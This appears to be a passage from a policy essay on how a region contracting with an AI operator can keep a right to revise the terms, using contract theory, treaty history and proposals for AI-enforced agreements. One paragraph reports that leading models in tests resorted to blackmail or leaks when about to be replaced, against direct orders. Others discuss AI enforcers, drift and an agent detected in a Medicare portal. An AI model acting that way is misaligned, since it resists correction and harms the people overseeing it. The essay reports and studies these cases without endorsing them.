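In the United States, the main recent commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check this monitoring, let an outside auditor assess it, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems.

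The accord offers these measures for the good of "the American people and the world", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But those people are not parties to the accord and have no right under it to reopen it. The companies will meet regularly to write the detailed standards. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor or single way of testing. None of its four layers requires a company to tell an outside organization that the company's model has entered its systems, so a company could follow all four and still notify the next health agency late.

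Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Arnold & Porter describe some indirect ways to hold the signatories to it. If a company broke its promise, regulators or private parties could sue it for unfair or deceptive practices, and the financial regulator could act if the promise had misled investors. Customers could also write the accord's controls into their contracts.

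Most of these routes punish a company for misleading someone. They would probably be less useful against a company that openly announced it was dropping its outside auditor, and they give nobody a way to demand stricter terms. Americans who want such terms have to persuade Congress. The accord says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time", but it sets no date for considering this.

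### From these cases to more capable AI

As with the treaties, a few well-known cases aren't enough to establish how often revision rights work, but they suggest that these difficulties are not confined to weak parties like the region. OpenAI's board had undisputed legal authority but was overpowered within five days. Australia, which has a national cyber intelligence agency, learned of a break-in only because the company responsible reported it.

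The outcome is much harder to predict with far more capable AI. OpenAI's employees prevailed because the company could not function without them. If AI systems did most of its research, a threat by 700 people to leave would carry less weight. The outcome would then depend more on who controlled the models and the computers, which could be the board, the chief executive or a cloud provider. The board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive than it did in 2023 if it controlled them, but might be unable to do so if the chief executive did.

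The deals between OpenAI and Microsoft are no better a guide, since each company still needed the other's money, computers, models or customers. The region's operator may eventually need nothing from the region. The agent in the Medicare portal left enough traces for OpenAI to detect it two months later. A more capable system might leave fewer, though better monitoring might catch it the same day.

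## Terms that keep a revision right usable

The region is best placed to protect its review clause in year one, when it still employs its engineers and can refuse to sign. It could ask for several kinds of terms, but most of them help with only one or two of the five steps from having a right to getting a result. A region that relies on a single term may still fail at another step.

### Shares that grow with the gain

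Indexing a payment to the yearly gain makes a review less necessary. If the gain rises from 100 to 1,000, a fixed payment of 55 stays the same, but a 55 percent share rises to 550 as long as the old terms continue. To receive the larger payment, the region doesn't have to notice the increase, agree on a demand or have any leverage. Oil-producing countries have used this approach since the 1960s in production-sharing contracts, which give the state a share of the oil.

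An index fails if the operator controls the measurement. If the operator pays a sister company 600 a year for software, the reported gain falls to 400 and the region's 55 percent share falls to 220. Film studios are notorious for this kind of accounting. Paramount told the humorist Art Buchwald, who had supplied the idea for *Coming to America*, that the film had made no net profit, although it took well over $100 million at the box office. In 1990 a judge found parts of the studio's formula for net profit unconscionable. The region could index its payment to something it can measure itself, such as litres of water supplied, but the payment would then follow the gain less closely.

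A high share for the region also gives the operator less reason to improve the service. An operator that keeps 45 percent of any increase in the gain won't spend 50 to raise it by 100, because it would get back only 45. The region could instead take 55 percent of the first 100 and 40 percent of anything above that. If the gain were already above 100, the operator would then keep 60 of the increase and make the investment. The region would still get 415 if the gain reached 1,000.

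### What applies if the talks fail

With a fixed payment of 55 and a gain of 1,000, expiry cut the region's income to 27.5 if the operator hardly needed the region, but raised it to 252.5 if the operator still did. Nobody knows in year one which case will apply, so the region could ask for the right to choose the default rule at the review. If the two cases are equally likely and the region always chooses correctly, it gets 153.75 on average, compared with 140 under automatic expiry, and never less than 55. This term protects the region's leverage, but a region that wrongly thinks the operator needs it will choose expiry and lose half its income.

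Another possible default is a decision by an outsider. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must pick one unchanged, which discourages extreme demands. Major League Baseball has settled some players' salaries this way since 1974. In 2021 Australia adopted it for disputes between news publishers and any large digital platform the government designated. The government designated none, but Google and Facebook signed deals with many publishers, apparently to avoid designation. Facebook had blocked news in Australia for about a week while parliament debated the law, and in 2024 its parent company said it would not renew its deals. The threat of arbitration was probably weaker against Facebook because the company could manage without news.

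Economists call the choice of such terms renegotiation design. In *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (1994), Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey showed that two parties can often avoid hold-up if their contract settles in advance what they must trade if talks fail and which side has the bargaining power.

Suppose the operator can spend 40 on sensors that raise the gain from 100 to 160. If the parties split the extra 60 equally, the operator gets 30, which is less than the sensors cost, so it doesn't invest. Now suppose the contract guarantees the region 65 and leaves the rest to the operator. The operator keeps the whole increase, so it buys the sensors. It has 55 after paying for them, and the region has 65. Each is 10 better off than under the original split, which gave the operator 45 and the region 55.

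The region may also need to invest, for instance by training nurses to use the scheduling system. It can't gain from bargaining under this contract, so its guarantee should include a set level of service as well as money. The region then keeps the benefit of using that service well.

Deposits and penalties for delay can shift bargaining power. If the operator deposits 20 with a bank and the region collects 2 for every month the review runs late, the region can wait for a better offer. But a region with all the bargaining power could also take the value of the sensors. The contract would then have to guarantee the operator at least 40 of the extra 60, which leaves the region no more than 20.

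The theory assumes that a court can enforce whatever the contract prescribes if talks fail. But a guaranteed level of hospital scheduling is worth little if the operator stops providing it and no one else can.

### Triggers that respond to dependence

A trigger based on measured dependence could open the review before the region's last engineers leave in year six. Bank loans often work this way. The borrower promises to keep its debt below a certain multiple of its earnings, and if it breaks the promise, the bank can demand new terms while the borrower can still pay.

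The trigger must leave enough time for a remedy to work. Suppose the region has 300 water staff, needs 200 to run the network and loses 30 a year. If a review takes one year and training replacements takes two, another 90 people will leave before the replacements are ready. The region therefore needs a review once its staff falls to 290, about four months after signing. When skills take this long to rebuild, it is probably simpler to require that the region's staff numbers not fall at all.

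A trigger could also depend on what the operator's AI systems can do, but such a threshold is hard to define, as OpenAI's clause on AGI showed. Testing what the region can do is easier. Once a year, its staff could run the water network for 48 hours without the operator, and the review would open if they failed. An outside inspector should choose the date, because staff who know it in advance can rehearse.

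Such tests mainly protect the step of noticing. They fail if the people who run them don't want to know the result. A council that has saved money by cutting the water department may not want to publish the result, and an operator that provides the test equipment may not want a review.

### Notice, audits and paid advisers

In the year-ten bargain, the region gets 22.5 if the operator could earn 60 elsewhere. If an auditor shows that the operator could earn only 40, the region gets 32.5. An audit with a one-in-four chance of finding this is worth 2.5 a year to the region, apart from anything else it might find.

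Auditors are less useful if the company they check also chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The region could likewise have the operator pay for the audit but let someone else choose the auditor.

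The region also needs someone to explain what the figures mean for its demand. German works councils, which represent a company's employees, can hire outside experts at the employer's expense. Since 2021, German law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the fee, so an unwilling employer can delay the appointment.

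A duty to give notice helps most if it applies before a change becomes hard to reverse. For example, the operator might have to give six months' notice before replacing the pumping controls with a system that only its own AI can run. But the operator wouldn't give notice of changes that it doesn't recognise as important.

### A body that can act for a dispersed group

Residents who have to organise from nothing in year ten will probably file their demand late. A standing body with its own staff and budget could collect their complaints, settle on a demand and file it on time.

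Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose trusted intermediaries for journalists, researchers, artists and others whose work AI companies use, in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Companies acquire data through billions of small transactions that hardly seem worth anyone's trouble. An intermediary could pool the data and bargain over payment, how companies may use the data and what they must report.

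Sellers who bargain together may break competition law. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask governments to create safe harbours, rules that make clear which alliances are legal. Australia's competition regulator has allowed regional newspapers to bargain jointly with Google and Facebook. The twenty regions that undercut one another for a data centre might need similar permission.

Permission to act together gives a body little leverage if the other side can get the same thing elsewhere. Vincent and colleagues want information producers to license their work in ways that keep AI companies from training on it indirectly. They also doubt that regulation alone would be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. But the companies could use the same influence to oppose the safe harbours.

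The body may also act in its own interest, as OpenAI did when it traded away the AGI clause. Members should at least be able to replace the body's leaders, and its income should come from a levy that neither the operator nor a dissatisfied council can cancel. Even then, the operator might offer the largest town a special deal to leave the group.

### Handing over control in stages

The region could hand over its buses first and its water network last, with a right to stop after each stage. While it still runs most of the services, it can compare the operator's results with its own and refuse to continue. Venture capitalists similarly protect themselves by investing in a young company in rounds.

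Staging can also rebuild the weaker party's capacity. Under treaties signed in 1977, the United States transferred the Panama Canal to Panama over about twenty years. Panamanians took over more of the jobs during that time, and a Panamanian became the canal's administrator in 1990, nine years before the final handover. A region that wanted its services back would need a similar schedule.

A staged transfer closely resembles the small concessions in Fearon's model, where the weaker state accepts each loss and ends with nothing. The contract therefore needs an overall limit as well as a test for each stage. For example, it could forbid any stage that would leave the region unable to run its water supply and payroll for ninety days. Each new stage should also require a new council vote, so the transfer stops if the council does nothing.

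Delay sacrifices a lot of value when the services work better together. If they yield 60 under separate management and 100 once the operator combines them, each year of waiting can reduce the yield by up to 40. The region will face pressure to skip stages, especially if the early ones go well.

### Step-in rights and a reserve of staff

A step-in right lets the public side take over a service if the operator fails or breaks the contract. It gives the region leverage and a way to put a result into effect when the operator resists it. The British government took over train services on the East Coast main line in 2009 and again in 2018, after private franchises failed. Most of the staff and the leased trains carried on under the new management.

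Taking over from an AI operator would be harder, because its models run in its own data centres. The contract could require the operator to leave a current copy of the software and records with a neutral company, as business customers sometimes require for source code. The region would also need staff who understood the software and enough computing power to run it. It can't be sure the copy works until someone has restored the service from it.

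A reserve of trained staff is the more direct protection. Suppose it costs the region 4 a year and keeps its fallback at 30.

| Year-ten position | Without a reserve | With a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Region's fallback | 5 | 30 |
| Operator's fallback | 60 | 60 |
| Region's share of the gain of 100 | 22.5 | 35 |
| Yearly cost of the reserve | 0 | 4 |
| What the region has left | 22.5 | 31 |

The reserve leaves the region 8.5 a year better off after the review. By then the region has spent 40, which it recovers in about five years (40/8.5 ≈ 4.7). If the new terms last for ten years, the region comes out 45 ahead over the two decades. It would still come out ahead if it borrowed the money at an interest rate below about 7.8 percent.

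These results depend heavily on how much of the fallback a small team can preserve. If the reserve holds the fallback at only 15, the region's share is 27.5. After paying for the reserve, the region is 1 a year better off, so it needs forty years to recover the 40. If the fallback is 13 or lower, the reserve never pays for itself through bargaining.

The calculation leaves out the reserve's value as insurance. A region that can restart its own water supply is safer if the operator goes bankrupt or its systems fail. If the region also owns a chokepoint like those in Mohseni's model, such as the control room every pump depends on, the operator's fallback may be worse too.

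Engineers who only read manuals will lose their skills. American pilots may not carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous ninety days, and the region's reserve should run part of the network about as often. The budget is also vulnerable, because a council can save 4 this year by closing the reserve, while most of the loss falls on whoever is in office after year ten. The operator, which loses 12.5 a year because of the reserve, could encourage the closure or hire the engineers.

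### Options the operator cannot bypass

An option lets the region impose a change. For example, the region might have the right to buy the sensors, the records and a copy of the local software in year ten, at a price set by a formula. This right would improve the region's fallback even if the region preferred to keep the operator.

Denver's water franchise of 1890 let the city buy the waterworks after twenty years at an appraised price. The city and the company fought in elections and in court over the price and their rights, and Denver completed the purchase only in 1918. A formula that leaves less to appraisers would shorten such disputes, but after ten years the price it gives may be far from what the assets are worth.

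The stronger side can also weaken an option by renegotiating it. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, options stopped protecting investment by AI agents once the buyer could renegotiate. An operator might similarly let the records decay or move them to a sister company, then offer the region a small sum to give up its option.

A neutral trustee could hold the records and the software from year one and transfer them as soon as the region pays. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that AI systems could eventually enforce terms even against the party that built those systems. A clause that bans renegotiation is a weaker protection, because the two parties can usually sign a new contract that cancels it. The ban is more effective if cancelling it also requires the consent of a third party, such as a residents' trust.

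Options don't solve every investment problem either. Edlin and Hermalin argue in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* that options work when investing raises the investor's own value for the asset, and so its bargaining position, by enough to outweigh the risk of hold-up. Otherwise, efficient investment is difficult and often impossible unless the parties have a suitable signal, such as a measure of the asset's quality. If the signal is unreliable, the contract needs terms so harsh that a court might treat them as a penalty and refuse to enforce them.

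### Rights that people cannot sell or waive

Members of a group can lose a shared right by selling it one at a time. If each unit in the example is a million euros, a better review is worth €12.5 million a year to the region's 100,000 adults, or €125 each. More than half of them must vote to call the review. If the operator offers €20 to anyone who signs away their vote, many will accept, because a single vote hardly ever decides the outcome. The operator can then keep €12.5 million a year for about €1 million, paid once. A ban on selling votes protects residents' ability to call the review together.

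Russia's privatisation vouchers are an example of a valuable right that a government gave people and let them sell. The vouchers were claims on company shares, not revision rights, but voting shares give their owners a say in who runs a company. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who helped design the programme, describe it in *Privatizing Russia* (1993). Between October 1992 and January 1993, 150 million Russians could each collect a voucher for 25 rubles, then about 5 US cents, and they collected almost 97 percent of the vouchers. Holders could use a voucher to bid for shares or sell it, for about $10 in mid-1993.

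Control mostly went to insiders. In 78 percent of the firms that had registered as companies by July 1993, the workforce chose a plan that let workers and managers buy 51 percent of the voting shares at a very low price. The average voucher auction sold only about a fifth of a firm's shares. Boycko and colleagues report that managers often bought more shares cheaply at these auctions or from their employees. *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (Moscow Times, 2010), by an adviser who had pushed for vouchers, describes the small portion sold at auction as part of a compromise with the managers.

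The Moscow Times' *The Voucher* credited Russia's voucher programme with creating a securities market and teaching millions of Russians what a dividend was. In a later book, also called *Privatizing Russia*, Boycko and colleagues counted 40 million shareholders by July 1994, which is only about a quarter of the number who could collect a voucher. Supyan, in *Privatization in Russia*, objects that citizens received formally equal vouchers but no effective mechanism for using them. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, had hoped that mass privatisation would revive the economy, but concluded that it tends to produce massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders in a country without good means of preventing this.

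A ban on selling vouchers would probably not have been enough. Many sellers needed the money, and keeping a small stake in a firm that its managers were looting might have brought them less than selling did. Czech citizens could not redeem their voucher points for cash, but most handed the points to investment funds, some of which stripped assets from the companies they controlled. Owners also needed information and courts that would enforce their rights.

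American copyright law shows more clearly what a ban on waivers can do. Under a 1909 law, authors could renew their copyright after 28 years, which gave them a chance to renegotiate once they knew what a work was worth. Publishers began to demand the renewal rights in advance, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld this. Congress responded in 1976 by letting authors end most transfers after 35 years, "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary". The singer Victor Willis used this right to recover his share of "Y.M.C.A." and other Village People songs. The right doesn't cover works that the law treats as made for an employer, so companies have a reason to label as many works as they can that way.

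A complete ban on waiving the review clause would prevent a region from trading it for something it values more, and an operator will pay less at signing to a region that can always seek a revision. A compromise would allow a waiver only after independent advice and two votes a year apart.

### The obsolescing bargain

The main objection to these terms is that strong revision rights deter investment. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company builds a mine, it can demand low taxes because it could go elsewhere. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or seize it. Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines in 1971.

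Companies that expect such treatment may stay away or invest a little at a time, so that the government always has future investment to lose. The region could then have strong rights to revise the terms but only a very small gain to which they apply. Companies may also try to influence the country's politics, or rely on treaties that let them claim compensation when a government changes the terms.

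The region could protect the operator's investment, but not the rest of its profits, by promising not to reset the terms until the operator had recovered the cost of its sensors with a reasonable return. The operator would then have a reason to exaggerate that cost, so it would need the same independent audit as the region's share.

Bargaining power may also shift towards the operator. The mining company in Vernon's theory couldn't move its mine, but an AI operator can move its models to another customer, while the region can't quickly get its engineers back. Stephen Kobrin tested the theory on manufacturing in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987) and found that power did not shift steadily to governments as it did in mining and oil. An operator that keeps supplying better models probably resembles a manufacturer with changing technology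 more than a mining company. But this argument is weaker for data centres, power lines and buried sensors, which a region could seize.

Room to revise the terms can even encourage investment. Choi and Triantis (2026) point out that a party that expects its bargaining power to grow may refuse to sign a long contract now unless it can reopen the terms later. Both sides then lose the benefits of starting early. Daniel Barnhizer, who reviewed their article for Jotwell, helped his uncle lease out a farm for oil and gas drilling. They waited for demand to rise and got much better terms than a neighbour who had signed early, but they missed almost two years of royalties.

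Choi and Triantis suggest setting the damages for breach below the actual loss and requiring good faith when the parties modify the contract. Suppose a farmer leases land to a driller for 10 a year and the market rent rises to 30. If the farmer must pay full damages of 20 for breaking the lease, he gains nothing by threatening to break it. If the contract caps damages at 8, he could lease the land to someone else for 30 and keep 22 after damages, so the driller should agree to raise the rent to about 22. The duty of good faith is meant to stop either side from using such threats merely to take the value of the other's investment.

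These terms favour whichever party grows stronger, which in the region's case is the operator. If damages were low, the operator could threaten to leave for a better customer in year ten. The region should therefore ask for a low charge for its own exit and full damages if the operator leaves, and expect to accept a somewhat lower share in return.

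## Fixing terms early instead of relying on later renegotiation

Even a region that secures all these protections may find in year ten that the operator no longer needs it. A region that expects little leverage at the review may do better to settle the most important terms in year one.

### A bargain before either side is ahead

In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Fin Moorhouse makes the case for great powers fixing terms early. He imagines the United States and China on the eve of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Without an agreement, one of them will gain enough of a lead to control 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1. Both governments think they have an even chance of winning.

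Moorhouse assumes that each government has logarithmic utility in what it controls, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A government would then value an even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 unit the same as a certain 100 units (√(10,000 × 1) = 100). An equal split would give each side 5,000.

The room for agreement shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

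| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an equal split to the gamble only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. If one side's chance is 99 percent, they can still make a deal, but that side will insist on at least 91 percent of the resources.

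Waiting for more information therefore reduces, on average, the amount left to bargain over, even when one side is already ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance, and next year's news will move that to either 65 or 95 percent, with equal probability. About 9,600 units will be left to bargain over if the lead narrows and 3,700 if it widens, an average of about 6,600, compared with 8,400 today. The leader may still want to hold out, but Moorhouse points out that the other side can offer it a larger share for signing now.

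Much of this depends on logarithmic utility. A government that valued every unit equally would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and gain nothing from sharing. Some governments may value units this way, especially if they believe they have a mission to remake the world.

Disagreement about the odds is less of a problem. If each government thinks its own chance is 90 percent, each values the gamble at 3,981 units and should still prefer 5,000. The model also leaves out other countries. They may be better off if two powers divide all future resources than if one power takes everything, but they would have no part in the agreement.

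The region has less to insure against than a great power does. Suppose that in year one nobody knows who will be stronger at the review. The region might get 22.5, as in the earlier example, or 65 if cheap rival operators have appeared. If the two outcomes are equally likely and both parties have logarithmic utility, the region would accept any guaranteed share above about 38 and the operator any above about 52. That leaves only about 10 of the 100 to bargain over, because neither party risks losing nearly everything.

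If both sides already expect the operator to be stronger later, uncertainty about future bargaining power gives them no reason to settle early. The region still has a good reason to do so, because it can refuse to sign in year one. A 55 percent share agreed then doesn't depend on what the region can refuse in year ten.

### Renegotiating in stages

The great powers could instead sign a deal that covers only the resources they expect to use in the next twenty years, and agree to negotiate again near the end of that period. This limits the damage if they misjudge the first deal. Moorhouse gives two warnings about this approach.

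If one side is more powerful when the terms are renegotiated, the new terms will reflect its power. A government that accepted an equal split as insurance against falling behind would lose that insurance just when it needed it. Intelsat's members could postpone the permanent terms because the United States expected its position to weaken, but a country that expects to pull ahead in AI would gladly wait.

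The parties may also compete for a stronger position as the expiry date approaches. Suppose they will divide 100, and each can spend 10 on preparing. If only one prepares, it gets 70, which leaves it with 60 after its spending and the other party with 30. Otherwise they split the 100 equally, so each ends up with 50 if neither prepares and 40 if both do. Each party does better by preparing whatever the other does, but if both prepare, each ends up with less than if neither had.

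Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees a similar danger in a treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI. Companies would know exactly when to lobby, and if developers were confident that governments would not renew the treaty, they could spend its last years preparing to expand. The treaty might then have to restrict these preparations as well, which would make it harder to enforce.

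A permanent agreement sets no date on which a party could legally benefit from having raced. The temptation to race remains, though, because a party that secretly builds a decisive lead can break the agreement at any time.

### Who would enforce the terms

The United States and China face a severe commitment problem because no court above them can enforce their agreements. Sanctions and a bad reputation do little to stop a government from breaking an agreement when it is about to win nearly everything.

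Both powers could grow in step while watching each other, and respond to small violations before they become large. According to Moorhouse, this requires that each can see what the other is doing, that no single violation is decisive, and that both care enough about the future. Suppose a 30 percent lead would be decisive. If one power cheats and gains 10 percentage points a year, the other has three years to detect it and respond, but only three months if AI research speeds up the gain to 10 points a month.

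The powers could make cheating less attractive by staying vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles for this reason. Similarly, each power might leave the other a way to disable its AI systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which asks how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, expects such checks to be much easier if only the most capable systems matter. Moorhouse still worries that one side could assemble the decisive technology in secret.

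The powers could also build the terms into the AI systems that carry out their policies. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that obey their government except when an instruction would violate a chosen treaty. They think such agents could help countries that lag in AI, which may doubt a leader's promise to share the benefits because the leader can withdraw it once far ahead. If the leader's agents refused to stop the payments, the promise would be nearly irrevocable.

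The other countries would quickly notice a missed payment, but they might take much longer to notice an agent breaking a ban on automated AI research inside a government's own network.

The agents also might not obey. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that leading models in tests have resorted to blackmail or leaks when they were about to be replaced, often against direct orders. Outsiders might hijack an agent, or an agent might reason that the treaty binds only states. A treaty can rule out that reading by naming the agents it covers. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a more basic problem with the proposal, which is that it assumes an agent can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse an illegal action.

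A more ambitious plan is for both powers to build a joint enforcer, such as a military force run by AI systems that are loyal to the agreement. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a single dominant power might enforce a constitution this way. The power would train an AI to understand and enforce the text, give it the means to do so, store copies in several places, and use the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Two countries could do something similar for a treaty, but they would also have to verify that all police and military AI systems in both countries were loyal to it. MacAskill thinks this verification would require advances in understanding what happens inside AI models.

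In *AGI and Lock-in*, published by Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that jointly designed AI systems could solve commitment problems. To prevent random drift, the three propose having many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote on difficult decisions. If each system errs independently one time in ten, a majority of three errs about 3 percent of the time. But voting doesn't help if all the systems learned the same flaw in training. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate internal drift, though they concede they can't rule out every source.

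Historically, capturing such an enforcer would have been the surest way to rule both countries. Moorhouse thinks this risk could matter much less if the AI systems were tamper-proof and easy to verify. But anyone who corrupted the design before both sides approved it could still end up controlling the force. Both countries would also have to trust the enforcer before it had faced a real dispute. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

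### Protecting a right to revise

An enforcer can leave some terms open to change. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An enforcer of the region's contract could publish the operator's accounts to help the region notice problems, hold the review on time so that the region can reach the forum, and carry out the result even if the operator objects.

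A perfect enforcer would not give the region leverage. If new terms need both sides' consent, the enforcer protects the operator's right to refuse as reliably as the region's right to ask. Similarly, even with a perfect enforcer, any permanent member of the Security Council could still block an amendment to the UN Charter. A revision procedure helps the weaker party only if the terms can change without the stronger party's consent, for example through a majority vote or an arbitrator's ruling. The stronger party has to agree to such a procedure when it signs.

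The amendment procedure also has to be part of the original terms. In MacAskill's design, the original AI checks later versions against its own goals. If those goals covered only the old terms, the AI would presumably treat a legitimate amendment as drift and block it.

Even a perfectly protected vote can lose its influence if someone can create enough new voters. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose designers can choose their preferences. If such systems could vote, an operator could create a million that share its preferences and win every review without breaking a rule. The original terms would therefore have to define who can vote and how that definition can change.

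### Contract tools for settling terms later

Parties can write terms for every case they can name, but not for cases nobody has thought of. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), therefore recommends that parties agree now to be bound by some later decisions, and set standards to limit those decisions. He surveys five legal tools for this, several of which show why an ordinary review clause is weak.

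- **Options** can also open a review. O'Keefe suggests giving one side an option to renegotiate once certain conditions are met.
- **Impossibility doctrines** release a party when an event destroys a basic assumption of the contract. A shipowner who has to sail 13,000 miles instead of 10,000 because the Suez Canal has closed still has to deliver the cargo. Changes in the market usually don't count either, so a tenfold rise in the operator's profits probably wouldn't free the region. Treaty law has a similar doctrine, but no state had ever invoked it successfully in court, according to a 2004 review that O'Keefe quotes.
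- **Standards** such as "due professional skill" work if a court can look to the practices of an industry. An American court refused to enforce a clause that required an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because it had nothing to measure those efforts against. A clause that only asks the region and its operator to seek a fair share might fail for the same reason.
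- **Renegotiation clauses** oblige the parties to talk. In a dispute between Kuwait and an oil company, a tribunal held that "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree."
- **Third-party resolution** gives the decision to an expert, a dispute board or an arbitrator. An expert is usually quicker and cheaper, but a party may need a court to enforce the decision. Treaties make arbitrators' awards easier to enforce abroad. A long contract should name the body that will choose the expert, since the expert may have retired or died by year ten.

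To protect a party whose bargaining power falls before the review, O'Keefe suggests making the stronger party pay heavily if the talks fail. Suppose the operator would have to pay the region 32.5 a year if talks failed in year ten. The region's fallback rises from 5 to 37.5, and the operator's falls from 60 to 27.5. The equal-surplus rule then gives the region 55 again, instead of 22.5.

A payment to the region raises its share by the full amount, because it improves the region's fallback and worsens the operator's. But this figure applies only to a gain of 100 and these particular fallbacks. A court may also refuse to enforce the payment as a penalty, and the operator may move its assets abroad before the talks begin. O'Keefe acknowledges that lawyers did not develop these tools for changes as radical as advanced AI could bring.

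### Deciding too early

If the region settles terms in year one, it does so without knowing what the operator's systems will be able to do or what its residents will want from them. It may sell rights to data that seem worthless at the time but turn out to be its main source of leverage.

Moorhouse worries about people who sign deals that are unwise given what they could have known at the time. He distinguishes these from fair bets that lose, such as insurance on a house that never burns down, which loses the homeowner money but was still sensible to buy. If people can no longer earn much by working, they may never recover from an unwise deal. Those who understand early what future resources are worth could also exploit those who don't, as in Russia's voucher programme.

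He considers several safeguards. Parties might have to pass a test to show that they understand the deal. A deal could also be void if a future AI model, chosen in advance, finds that it was ill-conceived when they made it. This rule would protect people from bad advice, but a party that only regrets the outcome could also try to use it. For example, an operator that had promised 55 percent of a gain that turned out to be enormous would have a strong incentive to argue that it had made an honest mistake.

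Moorhouse finds a cap on stakes more robust. If nobody can stake more than, say, 10 percent of their future resources, even the worst deal leaves them with 90 percent. He also mentions floors on possible losses.

### A fixed floor with revisable terms above it

Moorhouse proposes the cap for individuals, but his own example suggests that it would work well for great powers too. Suppose each government pledges only part of whatever it ends up with to the other:

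| Share each side pledges | Winner keeps | Loser has | Worth to each at even odds | Acceptable to the leader until its chance reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | – |
| 1% | 9,900 | 101 | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,001 | 3,001 | 98.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 92.5% |

A pledge of a tenth raises the value of the gamble from 100 to about 3,000 units, more than half the value of an equal split. It should also be easier to enforce than an equal split, because the winner would gain only 1,000 units by breaking it, instead of 5,000. These values again depend on logarithmic utility, which treats being left with almost nothing as extremely bad. People who are that averse to ending up with almost nothing can get most of the benefit of early terms from a modest guarantee and leave the rest open until they know more.

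Some proposals for AI treaties already combine fixed and revisable terms. Finke recommends limiting AI development for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, specifies the conditions for relaxing the limits. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has yet taken to build a leading AI data centre. If the organisation needed the leading states' approval to set its conditions, those states could stall it, as happened to the UN committee that was supposed to set a date for the Charter's review.

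*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) considers a framework convention for AI, another two-step approach in which states usually agree on general duties first and negotiate details in later protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on substances it already covers, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. Industry helped by finding substitutes for many of the banned chemicals, so few countries had much to lose from stricter limits.

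The fixed part of the region's contract should include whatever the region needs to use its revision right, such as access to the accounts, a reserve of staff and the rules for voting. It should also include a minimum income. The parties can leave prices, service levels and the rest of the gain open to revision.

However, the region could end up with only its minimum income. If the contract guarantees the region 30 percent and lets the operator keep the other 70 until they agree on something else, the operator has no reason to offer more. The contract therefore needs a separate default rule for the share still to be negotiated. Suppose the region is guaranteed 30 percent and the operator 40, and a bank holds the remaining 30 until they agree. Both then need a deal to get any of that money. If they split it equally, the region ends up with 45 percent, twice what it would get from an ordinary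 review.

An operator that could earn 60 elsewhere would leave rather than accept the other 55, so the contract also needs an exit charge of more than 5. If the gain grows to 1,000 and the operator could earn 950 elsewhere, the same percentages give it 550, and the exit charge has to exceed 400. An operator that thinks such growth unlikely in year one may accept a charge that rises with its outside earnings, but it would probably refuse once it could see the growth coming.
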